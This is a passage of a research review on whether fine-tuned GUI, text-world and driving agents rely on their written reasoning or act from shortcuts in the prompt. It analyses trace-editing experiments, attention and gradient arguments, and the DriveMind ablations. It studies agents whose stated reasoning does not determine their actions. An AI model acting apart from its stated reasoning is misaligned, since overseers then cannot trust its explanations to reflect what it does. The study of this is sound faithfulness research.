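Over a large dataset, the lowest average that the action term can reach is the conditional entropy H(A | X, C), which is the uncertainty about the action that remains when the model knows both the input and the trace. A model that ignored every trace could get down to H(A | X). So the most that the traces can save is

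I(A; C | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, C)

Suppose the screen shows a message with a single OK button. The input alone determines the action, so both entropies are zero and the trace does not reduce the loss. A model that never uses its trace therefore reaches the same loss as one that follows it exactly.

A model could also minimize the loss by relying on the trace, because a trace that reads "tap OK" determines the action too. The loss doesn't favor either route, so the outcome depends on which one the model learns more easily. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents tend to learn to predict the action directly from the prompt, because their prompts are much longer than their traces and receive most of the attention and training signal. When they trained models on mathematics, medicine and science questions with short prompts,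 the answers given with and without reasoning did not become more alike. That fits their explanation, but mathematics problems are also hard to answer without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length.

Recorded tasks also do little to teach a model that the text controls the tap. A model could learn this more easily if it saw the same screen twice, once with "tap cancel" and a tap on Cancel, and once with "tap confirm" and a tap on Confirm. Navigation recordings rarely contain such pairs. AITZ, one of the datasets used to train AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS, has only one run for each instruction.

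Grounding means finding the screen element that a description names. In grounding data, one screenshot can appear with many descriptions, each with its own coordinates, so the model needs the description to predict the right ones. In *Aguvis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on grounding first, then on planning and reasoning. An agent trained this way probably starts the second stage with a strong habit of following text, but could lose some of it once the screen and instruction are enough to predict the tap.

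#### Information and computation

When an agent is running, it writes its trace from x alone, so the trace can't contain any information about the right action that x lacks. Reasoning adds computation. If a user wants the cheaper of two phone plans, one priced monthly and the other yearly, the screen shows both prices, but the agent still has to multiply the monthly price by twelve to compare them. The shortcut therefore depends on whether the model can get from x to the action without writing anything down.

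After a model has seen a screen and its recorded action several times during fine-tuning, it has less to work out the next time, even if the step originally required some reasoning.

### Two cues that disagree

Most inputs don't fully determine the action, and most traces aren't perfect. A small example shows what a loss-minimising model does then. Suppose that each step has two possible actions, equally common in the data. What the model can infer from the screen points to the recorded action 95% of the time, and the trace points to it 85% of the time. Suppose also that the two cues make their errors independently. Out of 10,000 steps, we would expect:

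| | Trace points to the recorded action | Trace points to the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Screen points to the recorded action | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Screen points to the other action | 425 | 75 |

The cues disagree on 1,850 steps, and the screen is right on 1,425 of them, or 77%. The screen's odds of being right are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the trace's are 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7, so when they disagree, the odds that the screen is right are 19 to 5.7, or about 3.4 to 1, which is the same 77%.

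The model minimises its loss by giving the screen's action a probability of 77% whenever the cues disagree. If the agent always outputs its most probable action, it follows the screen every time. Its execution accuracy is then 95% and its reasoning accuracy 85%, with a reasoning gap of 14.25% and an execution gap of 4.25%. So a model can show the pattern that Dong and colleagues found even if training fully minimised its loss.

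In this example, the trace still affects the model's confidence, which rises from 95% to about 99% when the trace agrees with the screen and falls to 77% when it disagrees. The average loss drops from 0.20 to 0.14 (in natural-log units), so training does teach the model to read the trace. But the trace never changes which button the agent taps if the agent always picks the most probable one. If it instead sampled actions according to their probabilities, it would follow the trace in 23% of disagreements.

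Changing the two accuracies changes the result:

| Screen accuracy | Trace accuracy | How often the screen is right when the cues disagree | Cue that decides the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 89% | Screen |
| 95% | 85% | 77% | Screen |
| 95% | 98% | 28% | Trace |
| 70% | 85% | 29% | Trace |
| 50% | 85% | 15% | Trace |

Noisier traces strengthen the shortcut. The bottom row describes steps that require reasoning, like the phone plans, where predicting the action from the screen alone is no more accurate than a coin toss. On those steps the model does best by following its trace.

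Even if the errors are not independent, the screen is right in most disagreements. The number of steps where only the screen is right, minus the number where only the trace is right, always equals the difference in accuracy, here 10% of steps. If confusing screens tend to make both cues wrong at once, the cues disagree less often, but the screen is right in a larger share of those disagreements. For example, if both cues fail together on 2.75% of steps instead of 0.75%, the screen is right in 84% of disagreements.

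A screen accuracy of 95% is optimistic as an average for phone agents. GUI-Owl-7B chose the right action on only 59% to 73% of steps when Qu and colleagues had it answer without reasoning. A model with that accuracy should follow its trace if its traces are right 85% of the time. But accuracy varies a lot between steps, and a model can rely on the screen when it is familiar and on the trace otherwise, so we should expect shortcuts mainly on easy or familiar steps. This agrees with Qu and colleagues' finding that reasoning hurt on steps where the agent was already reliable without it.

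### How developers make the traces

During training, supervised fine-tuning always gives the model recorded reasoning traces, never its own, so only the accuracy of the recorded traces matters at that stage. Recorded traces can be much more accurate than any the agent will write itself, because their writers often knew the answer.

People who record phone tasks rarely write down their thoughts, so developers have a language model fill in the reasoning, as they did for AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for AITZ in *Android in the Zoo*. They gave the user's request and the coordinates of the recorded action to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, and asked it to describe the action. GPT-4V also wrote a thought and a description of the result. Three annotators then checked all of this text against the recorded action. When it didn't match, they corrected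 the action description and had GPT-4V write a new thought to fit it.

In one example, the request was to show the shopping cart on Walmart's website, and GPT-4V wrote that the agent must access the cart icon to view the items in the cart. This is a reasonable explanation of the tap, but GPT-4V wrote it after a person had already tapped the icon.

Xu and colleagues used a similar procedure for Aguvis. According to *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Xu's team gave GPT-4o the instruction, the previous actions and the current action, and asked for a brief thought and a one-sentence description. The thoughts average 56 or 85 tokens, depending on the version of the data. Yang and colleagues wanted richer reasoning, so they asked for an observation of the screen, a reflection and a plan, and their traces average 210 tokens. They also treated the recorded action as a reference, so the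 generator could choose a different one if there was a good enough reason.

#### Does writing the trace afterwards create the shortcut?

Because training minimises loss, a model trained on explanations written after the fact should learn to rely on them rather than ignore them. A trace written to fit the recorded action is an excellent predictor of that action. If the trace is right 98% of the time and the screen 95%, the loss-minimising model follows the trace when they disagree.

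AITZ provides some evidence that these thoughts are informative. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues added them to the prompt of CogAgent, an agent they had not trained on AITZ, its accuracy rose from 44.5% to 53.3% overall and from 51.5% to 66.2% on taps.

A model that learned to rely on such traces would have a different problem when it ran on its own. Its traces would contain more mistakes, and it would act on them. Most of these steps would fall in the "both wrong" quadrant, and few would be reasoning gaps.

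Training favors the shortcut over the reasoning only if some of the recorded traces are misleading. This could easily happen in Yang and colleagues' pipeline, because they always kept the coordinates from the original recording. If the generator picked a different button, or the original coordinates were inaccurate, the text would describe one target and the tap would land on another. On such an example, predicting the tap from the screen gives a lower loss than following the text.

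Yang and colleagues used two filters to remove examples like these:

- They ran another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, ten times on each step and dropped the step if fewer than three runs matched the recorded action.
- They had a larger model draw a box around the element named in the text, and dropped the step if the recorded tap fell outside it.

The filters kept 81,000 of 170,000 steps. They remove steps that are merely hard to predict as well as steps with misleading traces, so the number removed doesn't show how many traces were misleading. The filters may also unintentionally remove steps that need reasoning, because those may be the steps Qwen3-VL-8B can't predict from the input.

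*Aguvis* (CraftWarmAI, 2024), a Chinese-language walkthrough, reports that Xu and colleagues examined a sample of their Aguvis traces and found that 86.7% matched the intention of the recorded action. Another 7.8% were affected by noise in the original recordings, and 5.5% misread the action's purpose. If these secondhand figures are right, the 85% in the two-cue example is realistic for at least one widely used dataset.

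The evidence on AITZ gives less support to Dong and colleagues, who described its traces as long and sometimes inconsistent. Most AITZ thoughts are 30 to 70 words, much shorter than Yang and colleagues' traces, although the screen description and expected result add considerably to the length. Annotators also checked the text against the action, though they may have missed some errors. The format specifies "possible actions", so a thought can list several without choosing one. Still, nothing in the published procedure suggests that AITZ's traces are unusually unreliable.

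A direct route to the action can develop even when the reasoning traces were written before the actions. Liu and colleagues trained models on successful runs by GPT-5.4, which wrote its own reasoning before each action, and the models still became better at choosing actions without any reasoning.

#### Choosing before writing

Training on explanations could weaken the trace's role in another way. An agent has to choose the cart icon, at least provisionally, before it can write that it must access it. The loss term −log p(c* | x) therefore trains the model to pick a target before it writes the sentence that justifies it. The same early choice could then produce both the trace and the tap.

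Such an agent's text would usually match its tap, even if editing the text didn't change the tap. The two could also disagree if the model wrote about a different button partway through. This remains a hypothesis for phone agents. Esakkiraja and colleagues found early decisions in models that call software tools, but those were general reasoning models, not ones fine-tuned on phone recordings.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

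Researchers who train robots and cars by imitation have long known of a related problem, which Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a model learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the dashboard is visible, the recordings include a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions in the recordings very well, but it is useless on the road because the light only comes on after someone has braked. A model trained without the dashboard in view has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives better despite having less information.

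A learner's previous action can mislead it in the same way. People tend to repeat their last action, so copying it gives a low training loss. De Haan and colleagues printed the previous action as a small number on the screen of several Atari games, and their imitators played worse. Phone agents often receive a list of their previous actions too, so one could learn to scroll again after scrolling twice, with little use of what is on the page.

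For phone agents, a trace that GPT-4V wrote to fit a recorded tap resembles the brake light, because it is an effect of the action it predicts. An agent that relied on such traces could do very well on recordings but struggle when it has to use its own, less accurate traces. Learning to rely on the screen instead may protect the agent's accuracy, though the trace then no longer explains what the agent does.

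De Haan and colleagues concluded that recordings alone could not reveal the true causes of an expert's actions. They identified these causes by intervening, either asking the expert what to do in chosen situations or letting the learner act and observing how well it did.

### Long traces and imprecise taps

Yang and colleagues argue instead that fine-tuning trains the action too little. Standard fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, and a long reasoning trace has far more tokens than a pair of coordinates. Suppose a command takes 70 tokens, about as many as their smaller models produced when they skipped the reasoning, and 10 of those are coordinates. With a 210-token trace, the reasoning makes up 75% of the training text and the coordinates less than 4%. With a 56-token trace, the shares are 44% and 8%.

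On this account, the agent learns to write good reasoning but not to tap precisely. It would write that it should close the pop-up, but its tap would miss the button. This kind of failure, an execution gap, was the more common one in Dong and colleagues' results.

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B in three ways and measured its grounding accuracy on the ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark. Training it to predict coordinates from a description of the target improved accuracy a little. Training it on full commands without traces made accuracy slightly worse, and training it on long traces followed by commands made it much worse. Accuracy also fell as responses got longer, dropping especially sharply above 250 tokens.

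The result for long traces is convincing, but it doesn't establish the cause. The original model was also less accurate when its responses were longer, before Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on long traces, so uneven weighting in their training can't explain that pattern. Perhaps harder targets lead to longer responses, or a long passage of text makes it harder for the model to use the image when it writes the coordinates.

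Another comparison makes it more plausible that the text distracts the model. Yang and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning traces, so that each could work either way. The 3-billion-parameter model found the right element 79.4% of the time without reasoning and 73.8% with it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 85.6% and 81.4%. Both models could therefore locate some targets that they missed when they wrote a trace first. But giving the action tokens more weight in training recovered part of the loss, as the imbalance account predicts.

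Short traces may not do the same damage. CraftWarmAI reports that requiring Aguvis to write a plan before every command reduced its grounding errors by 20% compared with making the plan optional. Aguvis is a different model, so this isn't a clean test of trace length, but it suggests that reasoning before a tap isn't harmful in itself.

### Where each explanation should hold

Both explanations could be true, since an agent could take shortcuts on some steps and tap imprecisely on others. The shortcut explanation should hold on familiar screens, where the model can predict the action directly and that prediction is more reliable than its traces. The imbalance explanation should hold after training on long traces, particularly when a tap has to hit a small target.

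Dong and colleagues' results for CAGUI fit the shortcut explanation fairly well. AgentCPM-GUI, which had trained on similar recordings, showed mostly reasoning gaps, while the two UI-TARS agents, which had not, showed mostly execution gaps. Long traces probably didn't cause those execution gaps, because Yang and colleagues classify UI-TARS's reasoning as short. Unfamiliar screens are a simpler explanation.

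Yang and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter model without reasoning traces after supervised training that included them and put extra weight on the action tokens. Skipping the trace raised its accuracy on recorded web tasks from 32.0% to 37.1%, but lowered it from 44.5% to 42.7% on recorded phone tasks that gave only a general goal. On AndroidWorld, where the agent carries out whole tasks on a live phone system, its success rate fell from 13.0% to 8.7%. We would expect this pattern if direct prediction works in situations similar to the recordings and reasoning helps in situations they don't cover. But the drop on AndroidWorld amounts to only about five of its 116 tasks.

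When neither model wrote a trace, the one trained with traces also beat the one trained without them on all four measures that Yang and colleagues compared. Learning to reason in text seems to have helped the model choose actions even when it wrote no reasoning.

#### Experiments that would tell them apart

Editing the reasoning trace would be a fairly direct way to tell a shortcut from imprecise tapping. If someone changes "confirm" to "cancel" in the trace, an agent with a shortcut should still tap Confirm, while an agent that taps imprecisely should aim for Cancel and sometimes miss.

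Poor precision should produce taps on the wrong spot, so it can't explain the many steps in Qu and colleagues' sample where GUI-Owl-7B departed from its trace by choosing the wrong type of action.

Longer training would distinguish token imbalance from the shortcut. The loss is the sum of a trace term and an action term, and a sufficiently large model can minimise both, whatever their relative weights. Token imbalance therefore affects how quickly the model learns to tap accurately, and the problem should fade with enough varied data. The shortcut would remain because it is present even at the minimum of the loss. In the two-cue example, perfect training leaves the reasoning gap at 14.25%.

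A developer could also train copies of one model on the same actions with different traces: the originals, carefully corrected versions, and versions shuffled between steps. Shuffled traces carry no information about the action, so a model trained on them should learn to ignore the text. If the model trained on the original traces responded to edits about as little as the one trained on shuffled traces, that would be strong evidence for the shortcut. If training on corrected traces restored the response, the cause would be the poor quality of the original traces.

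The two explanations imply opposite changes to training. Yang and colleagues give the action tokens more weight so that the agent taps more precisely. Liu and colleagues remove the action tokens from the loss on some examples so that the agent gets less practice at predicting actions directly from the prompt. Choosing the wrong change could make the problem worse, since extra weight on the action tokens could strengthen a shortcut, and removing them from the loss could make taps less precise.

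## Does training on reasoning traces make actions depend on them more?

Training on reasoning traces probably doesn't make actions depend on them more, at least for the agents that Liu and colleagues tested at intervals during training. These agents learned from recordings that put a reasoning trace before every action. As training went on, they got better at choosing actions without a trace, while the benefit of writing one stayed about the same. They also became harder to redirect with a trace that pointed to a different action. This resistance is the best evidence that their actions came to depend less on the traces, but it could have other causes. An older study of question answering also found the opposite effect.

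### Acting with and without a trace

The agents worked in three environments. ALFWorld describes a household in text, with tasks such as putting a cool tomato in the microwave. ScienceWorld is a text-based world for experiments from the elementary school science curriculum. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right software functions. At each step, the prompt includes the task, recent observations and actions, and the current observation. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it also lists the available actions.

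Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes on successful runs by GPT-5.4 and saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, at successive points in training. At each checkpoint they collected two actions for the same prompt. The model took one action after writing its reasoning. To get the other, called the prompt action, they began the model's response with the tag that introduces an action, so that it had to act immediately.

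At later checkpoints, the models' prompt actions and the actions they chose after reasoning both matched the recorded action more often, and the two accuracies rose in parallel. The two actions also agreed with each other more often. If training had taught the models to make better use of their reasoning, the accuracy of the actions chosen after reasoning should have risen faster. Liu and colleagues present these trends as curves and quote almost no values, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its size.

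The pattern was similar when the agents carried out whole tasks of a kind they hadn't trained on, such as the tomato task (the researchers had kept all cooling tasks out of training). Agents succeeded more often when they reasoned before acting, but this advantage didn't grow with training. Since one early mistake can decide a whole run, Liu and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the actions chosen with and without reasoning for the same step and asked which was better. It chose the reasoned action about as often at late checkpoints as at early ones. Its choices matched human judgment on 93 of the 100 examples that the researchers checked by hand.

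These comparisons don't show what a model does with a trace that contradicts its prompt action, so the researchers took a random trace that led to a different action, inserted it as if the model had written it, and made the model act. Later checkpoints kept their prompt action more often in all three environments, and the researchers saw similar trends in a Llama model and during reinforcement learning with GRPO.

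Agents also tended to keep the prompt action more often on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. This is some evidence against the idea that shortcuts are strongest in situations similar to ones the agent has seen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models reason less well about unfamiliar tasks, so their reasoning has less effect on the action.

### Does the prompt win because it is longer?

Liu and colleagues attribute these results to the length of agent prompts. A language model reads earlier text through attention. For each new token, each of its attention heads takes a weighted average of vectors that carry information from the tokens so far:

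o = Σ αᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value vector of token i, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. When the models produced an action, nearly 80% of the weight fell on the prompt and the rest on the trace.

Now let L be the training loss on an action token. Differentiating gives

∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢδ, where δ = ∂L/∂o

Every token receives the same correction δ, scaled by its attention weight, so a prompt with 80% of the weight gets 80% of the training signal that travels along this route. Liu and colleagues also measured the gradient directly and found that the prompt's share was about 73% in ALFWorld, 77–79% in ScienceWorld and 83–85% in BFCL. They argue that training on actions therefore strengthens the direct route from prompt to action more than the route through the trace.

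The formula is correct, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. A single matrix produces the value vectors for all tokens in a given attention head. When the prompt's share of the gradient changes this matrix, it also changes how the model reads the trace. The formula also leaves out how training changes the attention weights themselves. If sᵢ is the score that determines token i's weight, then

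∂L/∂sᵢ = αᵢ δ·(vᵢ − o)

Training raises a token's attention score whenever moving the output towards that token's vector would reduce the loss. A word in the trace that names the right action can therefore gain attention even if the prompt is very long. It gains attention slowly if its initial weight is small, so a long prompt may receive more attention early in training, but the equation doesn't guarantee that this will last.

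#### What the shares measure

Tokens that receive a lot of attention don't necessarily have much influence. Language models attend heavily to a few tokens that carry little information, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this pattern across many architectures. The usual example is the first token of the input, which received 52% of all attention on ordinary web text in *From Attention to Activation* (2024). *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token's value vectors are unusually small, so attention to it passes on little information. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing individual attention heads that focused on this token had minimal effects on a test of general knowledge.

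The first token in an agent's input belongs to the prompt. Liu and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and heads, and they don't mention correcting for this effect. If the first token took 52 of the prompt's 80 points, the rest of the prompt would have 28 and the trace 20, a much smaller imbalance.

Liu and colleagues also report that more than half of the positions with the highest attention are in the prompt, and conclude that the prompt gets more attention than its length would imply. But if, for example, 80% of the tokens were in the prompt, about 80% of randomly chosen positions would be too, so "more than half" could be below chance. The paper gives no token counts, so we can't check this.

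The gradient shares have the same limitation because they add up contributions from every token. A 73% share for the prompt means that it gets 2.7 times as much gradient as the trace. If an ALFWorld prompt is more than 2.7 times as long as its trace, the average trace token gets more gradient than the average prompt token. Liu and colleagues say that they measure totals because they consider the prompt's length part of the problem.

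#### Short prompts

Liu and colleagues saw little rise in agreement on short-prompt questions, which came from MATH (competition mathematics), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). These questions differ from the agent tasks in more than prompt length. An agent repeatedly meets the same kinds of rooms, objects and commands, and often chooses from a list of available actions, so it has many chances to learn which action usually comes next. A fairer test would keep the task the same and vary the amount of history in the prompt. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld prompts already have a setting for this.

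There is also evidence that a shortcut can form without a long prompt. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on questions only a few tokens long, such as which of three people is tallest, with traces that listed the relevant values. Partway through training, the models often gave correct answers after incorrect traces, which Dong and colleagues call a reasoning gap. The gap was larger for harder questions.

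The gap closed with further training, so Liu and colleagues, who made only five passes through their data, may have stopped too early. But the gap had to shrink as the traces improved. By the end, the traces for the comparison and sorting questions were right 91–99% of the time, so few answers could still follow a wrong trace. When Pengmei and colleagues looked for the tokens that determined the answers to these questions, they found no clear pattern in the models that wrote traces. The traces and answers ended up matching, but we can't tell from this whether the models used the traces.

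### Other explanations for the same curves

#### Better agents in general

A model that understands its task better should choose better actions with or without reasoning. We would therefore expect general improvement to produce the parallel rise in accuracy even if the model used its traces exactly as before.

A constant gap could even hide an improvement in reasoning. Suppose prompt actions improve from 40% to 60% correct and reasoned actions improve from 50% to 70%, so the gap stays at 10 points. If reasoning never changes a correct action to a wrong one, it fixes 10 of every 60 mistakes at first and 10 of every 40 later, an increase from 17% to 25%.

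Agreement also rises partly because accuracy does. If the two kinds of action are 90% and 95% accurate, they must agree on at least 85% of steps, whereas at 40% and 50% they needn't agree on any. A more informative test would be whether the model increasingly makes the same mistakes with and without reasoning.

Training can also improve the traces a model writes without changing how it uses them. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, separated these effects by swapping traces for addition problems between checkpoints from three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning. A given set of traces led to similar accuracy in all three checkpoints, but traces from the reinforcement learning checkpoint led to higher accuracy in each. So reinforcement learning mainly improved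 how the model wrote traces.

Dalton also blocked the model's attention to individual statements in a trace and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking statements that applied a carried digit changed predictions more after DPO and reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. At least in arithmetic, then, later training made the model more sensitive to the important parts of its reasoning, though accuracy did not improve comparably after DPO.

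#### Traces that deserve to be ignored

The results of the test with substituted traces are harder to explain by general improvement, but a substituted trace may not fit the agent's situation. A random trace from ALFWorld might call for picking up a mug when there is no mug in the room and that action isn't on the list. Sticking with the prompt action is then sensible, and a better agent should do so more often.

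The effect was also strongest for what Liu and colleagues call shorter truncations, which presumably means they inserted only a small part of the trace. A short fragment may end before reaching a recommendation, and then an agent that keeps the prompt action is hardly overruling the reasoning.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) avoided the problem of missing objects. Their agent had to archive log files without moving any that were locked. They wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, then gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104 pairs, exactly as often as when the file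 was unlocked.

When a later event had reversed the file's status and the agent had to work out its current state, swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

Mouseli and Moayedi used general models that they hadn't fine-tuned on the task, so their results don't contradict Liu and colleagues'. But the results show that a model can follow a plausible trace even when it conflicts with evidence in the prompt. If Liu and colleagues' later checkpoints also resisted traces that were wrong about only one fact, we could be much more confident that training had weakened the traces' influence.

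#### More confident agents

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* suggests another reason why later checkpoints might be harder to redirect. Its agents moved around a grid, always choosing from the same four moves. When the researchers gave an agent part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move from that other decision and 0.13–0.17 to its original move.

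The researchers then added a single sentence endorsing the agent's second choice. This changed the preferred move every time if the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more.

Training usually makes a model more confident, which could produce Liu and colleagues' result even if the model gave traces the same weight throughout. Suppose the prompt favours the original action by odds of 2 to 1 and a trace favours another action by 5.7 to 1. The model will then favour the trace's action, but if training raises the prompt's odds to 19 to 1, it will favour the original action despite the same trace. Liu and colleagues also found that resistance to conflicting traces stopped rising when they left the action tokens out of the loss on some examples, but that change could have worked by limiting the model's confidence.

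The reason hardly matters to someone supervising the agent, because either way the agent's action is less likely to follow its written reasoning when the two conflict.

### Earlier results from question answering

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned models on question answering, mostly using answers alone. They then had the models reason, and checked whether the answers changed when they cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or replaced part of it with filler. After training on medical or common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct more often gave the same answer when part of its reasoning was missing, which suggests that its answers depended less on the reasoning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little.

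The quality of the reasoning may explain part of this. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama model responded to a question about an eye infection by repeating, step after step, "This is a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately," which could not help it choose a diagnosis. Lobo and colleagues trained on answers alone except for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they included the worked solutions. Llama models trained on GSM8K relied on their reasoning more than those trained on the medical or common-sense questions. This is consistent with training on traces preserving their influence, but it could also be because mathematics needs written steps more than the other subjects do.

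Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, compared training with and without traces more directly. They took a question such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and replaced its trace with one that GPT-4 had written for a different question, in this case about Neptune. They then measured how far accuracy fell, since a model that follows its trace should now get the original question wrong. For the 3-billion-parameter model T5-3B, the results were:

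| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.4 points | 19.4 points |
| Fine-tuning with traces | 32.2 points | 29.2 points |

Training with traces made answers considerably more sensitive to the traces on both StrategyQA and QuaRel. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and QuaRel consists of multiple-choice questions about how quantities affect each other.

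Liu and colleagues cite work by Paul and colleagues as showing the same effect in mathematics, but the evidence there is weaker because the GSM8K tests only compared existing models that differed in many ways. Two 11-billion-parameter models trained on traces lost 31.2 and 25.0 points when the trace changed, while LLaMA-2-7B, which had no such training, lost 27.5.

Even the question-answering result may be partly due to copying. Paul and colleagues note that the traces for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that the model learned to copy it. Copying makes the answer depend on the trace. Likewise, an agent that always tapped the button named in its trace would pass an overwriting test even if the rest of its reasoning had no effect.

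The 2024 and 2026 results can both be right because they compare different things. Paul and colleagues compared a model trained to answer from traces with one that apparently wasn't, and the answering model always received traces written by a separate model. Liu and colleagues compared earlier and later checkpoints of agents that all trained on traces. A model could learn to use traces early in training and then rely on them less as it becomes familiar with the task. Testing this would require training copies of one agent with and without traces, and giving both the same altered reasoning at every checkpoint.

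## What happens to a driving agent's plan when its reasoning is removed or contradicted?

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found that driving agents planned about equally well with and without written reasoning. When the researchers replaced an agent's stated decision with an incompatible one, its planning scores barely changed, but scores fell sharply when they removed the car's speed and recent path. The researchers explain this with the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the agents learn to plan mainly from written data about the car's own motion, and that their reasoning is a byproduct that doesn't cause the plan. The results support this for ordinary driving, but some of the experiments would have given the same results for an agent that followed its reasoning.

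### The DriveMind experiments

Song and colleagues built a dataset called DriveMind from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving recordings. Each of its roughly 50,000 samples keeps four parts separate:

- images from eight cameras, all showing the same moment
- text giving the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and the next point on its route, which the researchers call "priors"
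- a reasoning trace about lanes, traffic lights, weather and nearby road users, ending in a driving decision
- the path that the human driver took over the next three seconds

The researchers could therefore train versions of the same agent with different parts missing. Their main agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images and text. They fine-tuned it to write the trace and then the path, given as a position and velocity for every 0.2 seconds.

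They scored the plans in two ways. The open-loop score compares each plan with the human driver's path:

open-loop score = 100 × M × (2A + 2F + H + K) / 6

Each letter is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. M fails if more than 30% of the plans in a scenario are misses, meaning they stray more than 6 metres from the human's path at some point in the three seconds. A fails if the average distance from that path exceeds 8 metres, and F fails if the final distance does. H fails if the average heading is off by more than 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, and K fails if the final heading is.

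For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows the agent's plans, and the agent replans from wherever the car ends up. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The score is zero if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of scores for direction of travel, time to collision, progress, speed and comfort.

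These are the scores for three-second plans:

| Agent | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, images and priors | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| With reasoning and images, without priors | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| With everything, but the stated decision swapped for an incompatible one | 92.39 | 92.17 |

The raw distances also show no benefit from reasoning, which the scores' generous thresholds could have hidden. On average, the plans ended 1.02 metres from the human's position both with and without reasoning, and 0.98 metres away when the agent had neither reasoning nor images. The collision rate was slightly lower with reasoning (2.15% against 2.55%), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

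A second model, LLaVA-1.6, gave similar results. It scored 92.22 and 91.32 with nothing removed, and 93.03 and 92.87 without reasoning or images. Agents also kept high scores when given their priors with images from a different scene.

### How an agent can drive without seeing the road

DriveMind's published example shows how much of a plan can be predicted from the priors. The car is following a gentle left curve. Over the past three seconds, its sideways velocity went from −1.27 to −0.85, −0.45 and −0.10 metres per second. The last increase was 0.35. If the velocity kept rising by that much each second, it would be 0.25 after one second and 0.60 after two. The human driver's values were 0.28 and 0.63. An agent could plan most of this curve by continuing the trend, without seeing the road or reasoning about it.

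Driving researchers knew about this shortcut before agents wrote out their reasoning. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a simple model could do well on nuScenes, another driving benchmark, by relying on the car's own speed and motion. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that extending the car's motion in a straight line is sometimes enough, and attributes this to the choice of test scenes and metrics. Li, Tian and colleagues also report in *Drive-R1* that driving models rely heavily on history and can plan well without really understanding the images.

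Song and colleagues sorted the test scenarios by difficulty to see whether the shortcut fails in harder traffic. Each cell gives the open-loop score, then the closed-loop score.

| Scenarios | With everything | Without reasoning or images | Without priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 91.31 / 88.56 | 91.53 / 88.84 | 44.15 / 71.50 |
| General | 92.54 / 95.74 | 93.48 / 95.66 | 55.59 / 84.37 |
| Simple | 95.52 / 96.82 | 95.42 / 97.03 | 77.02 / 90.23 |

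The agent without reasoning or images did as well as the full agent even in hard scenarios, which include turns and lane changes. But these scenarios are grouped by type of manoeuvre, not by whether the driver had to change what the car was already doing. In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the agent without images scored 95.06 in closed-loop tests, against 95.27 for the full agent. The agent without images couldn't see the pedestrian, but its priors presumably showed that the car had slowed or stopped.

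Ordinary driving may therefore seldom need written reasoning. Two projects that trained agents to choose when to reason also suggest this. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) reports that its agent used its extra reasoning step only in challenging scenes. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) gives two examples. In a simple scene, a model that always reasoned treated a distant object as critical and planned a path off the drivable area. In a harder scene, a model that never reasoned misjudged its distance from the car ahead.

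### Any planner needs to know its speed

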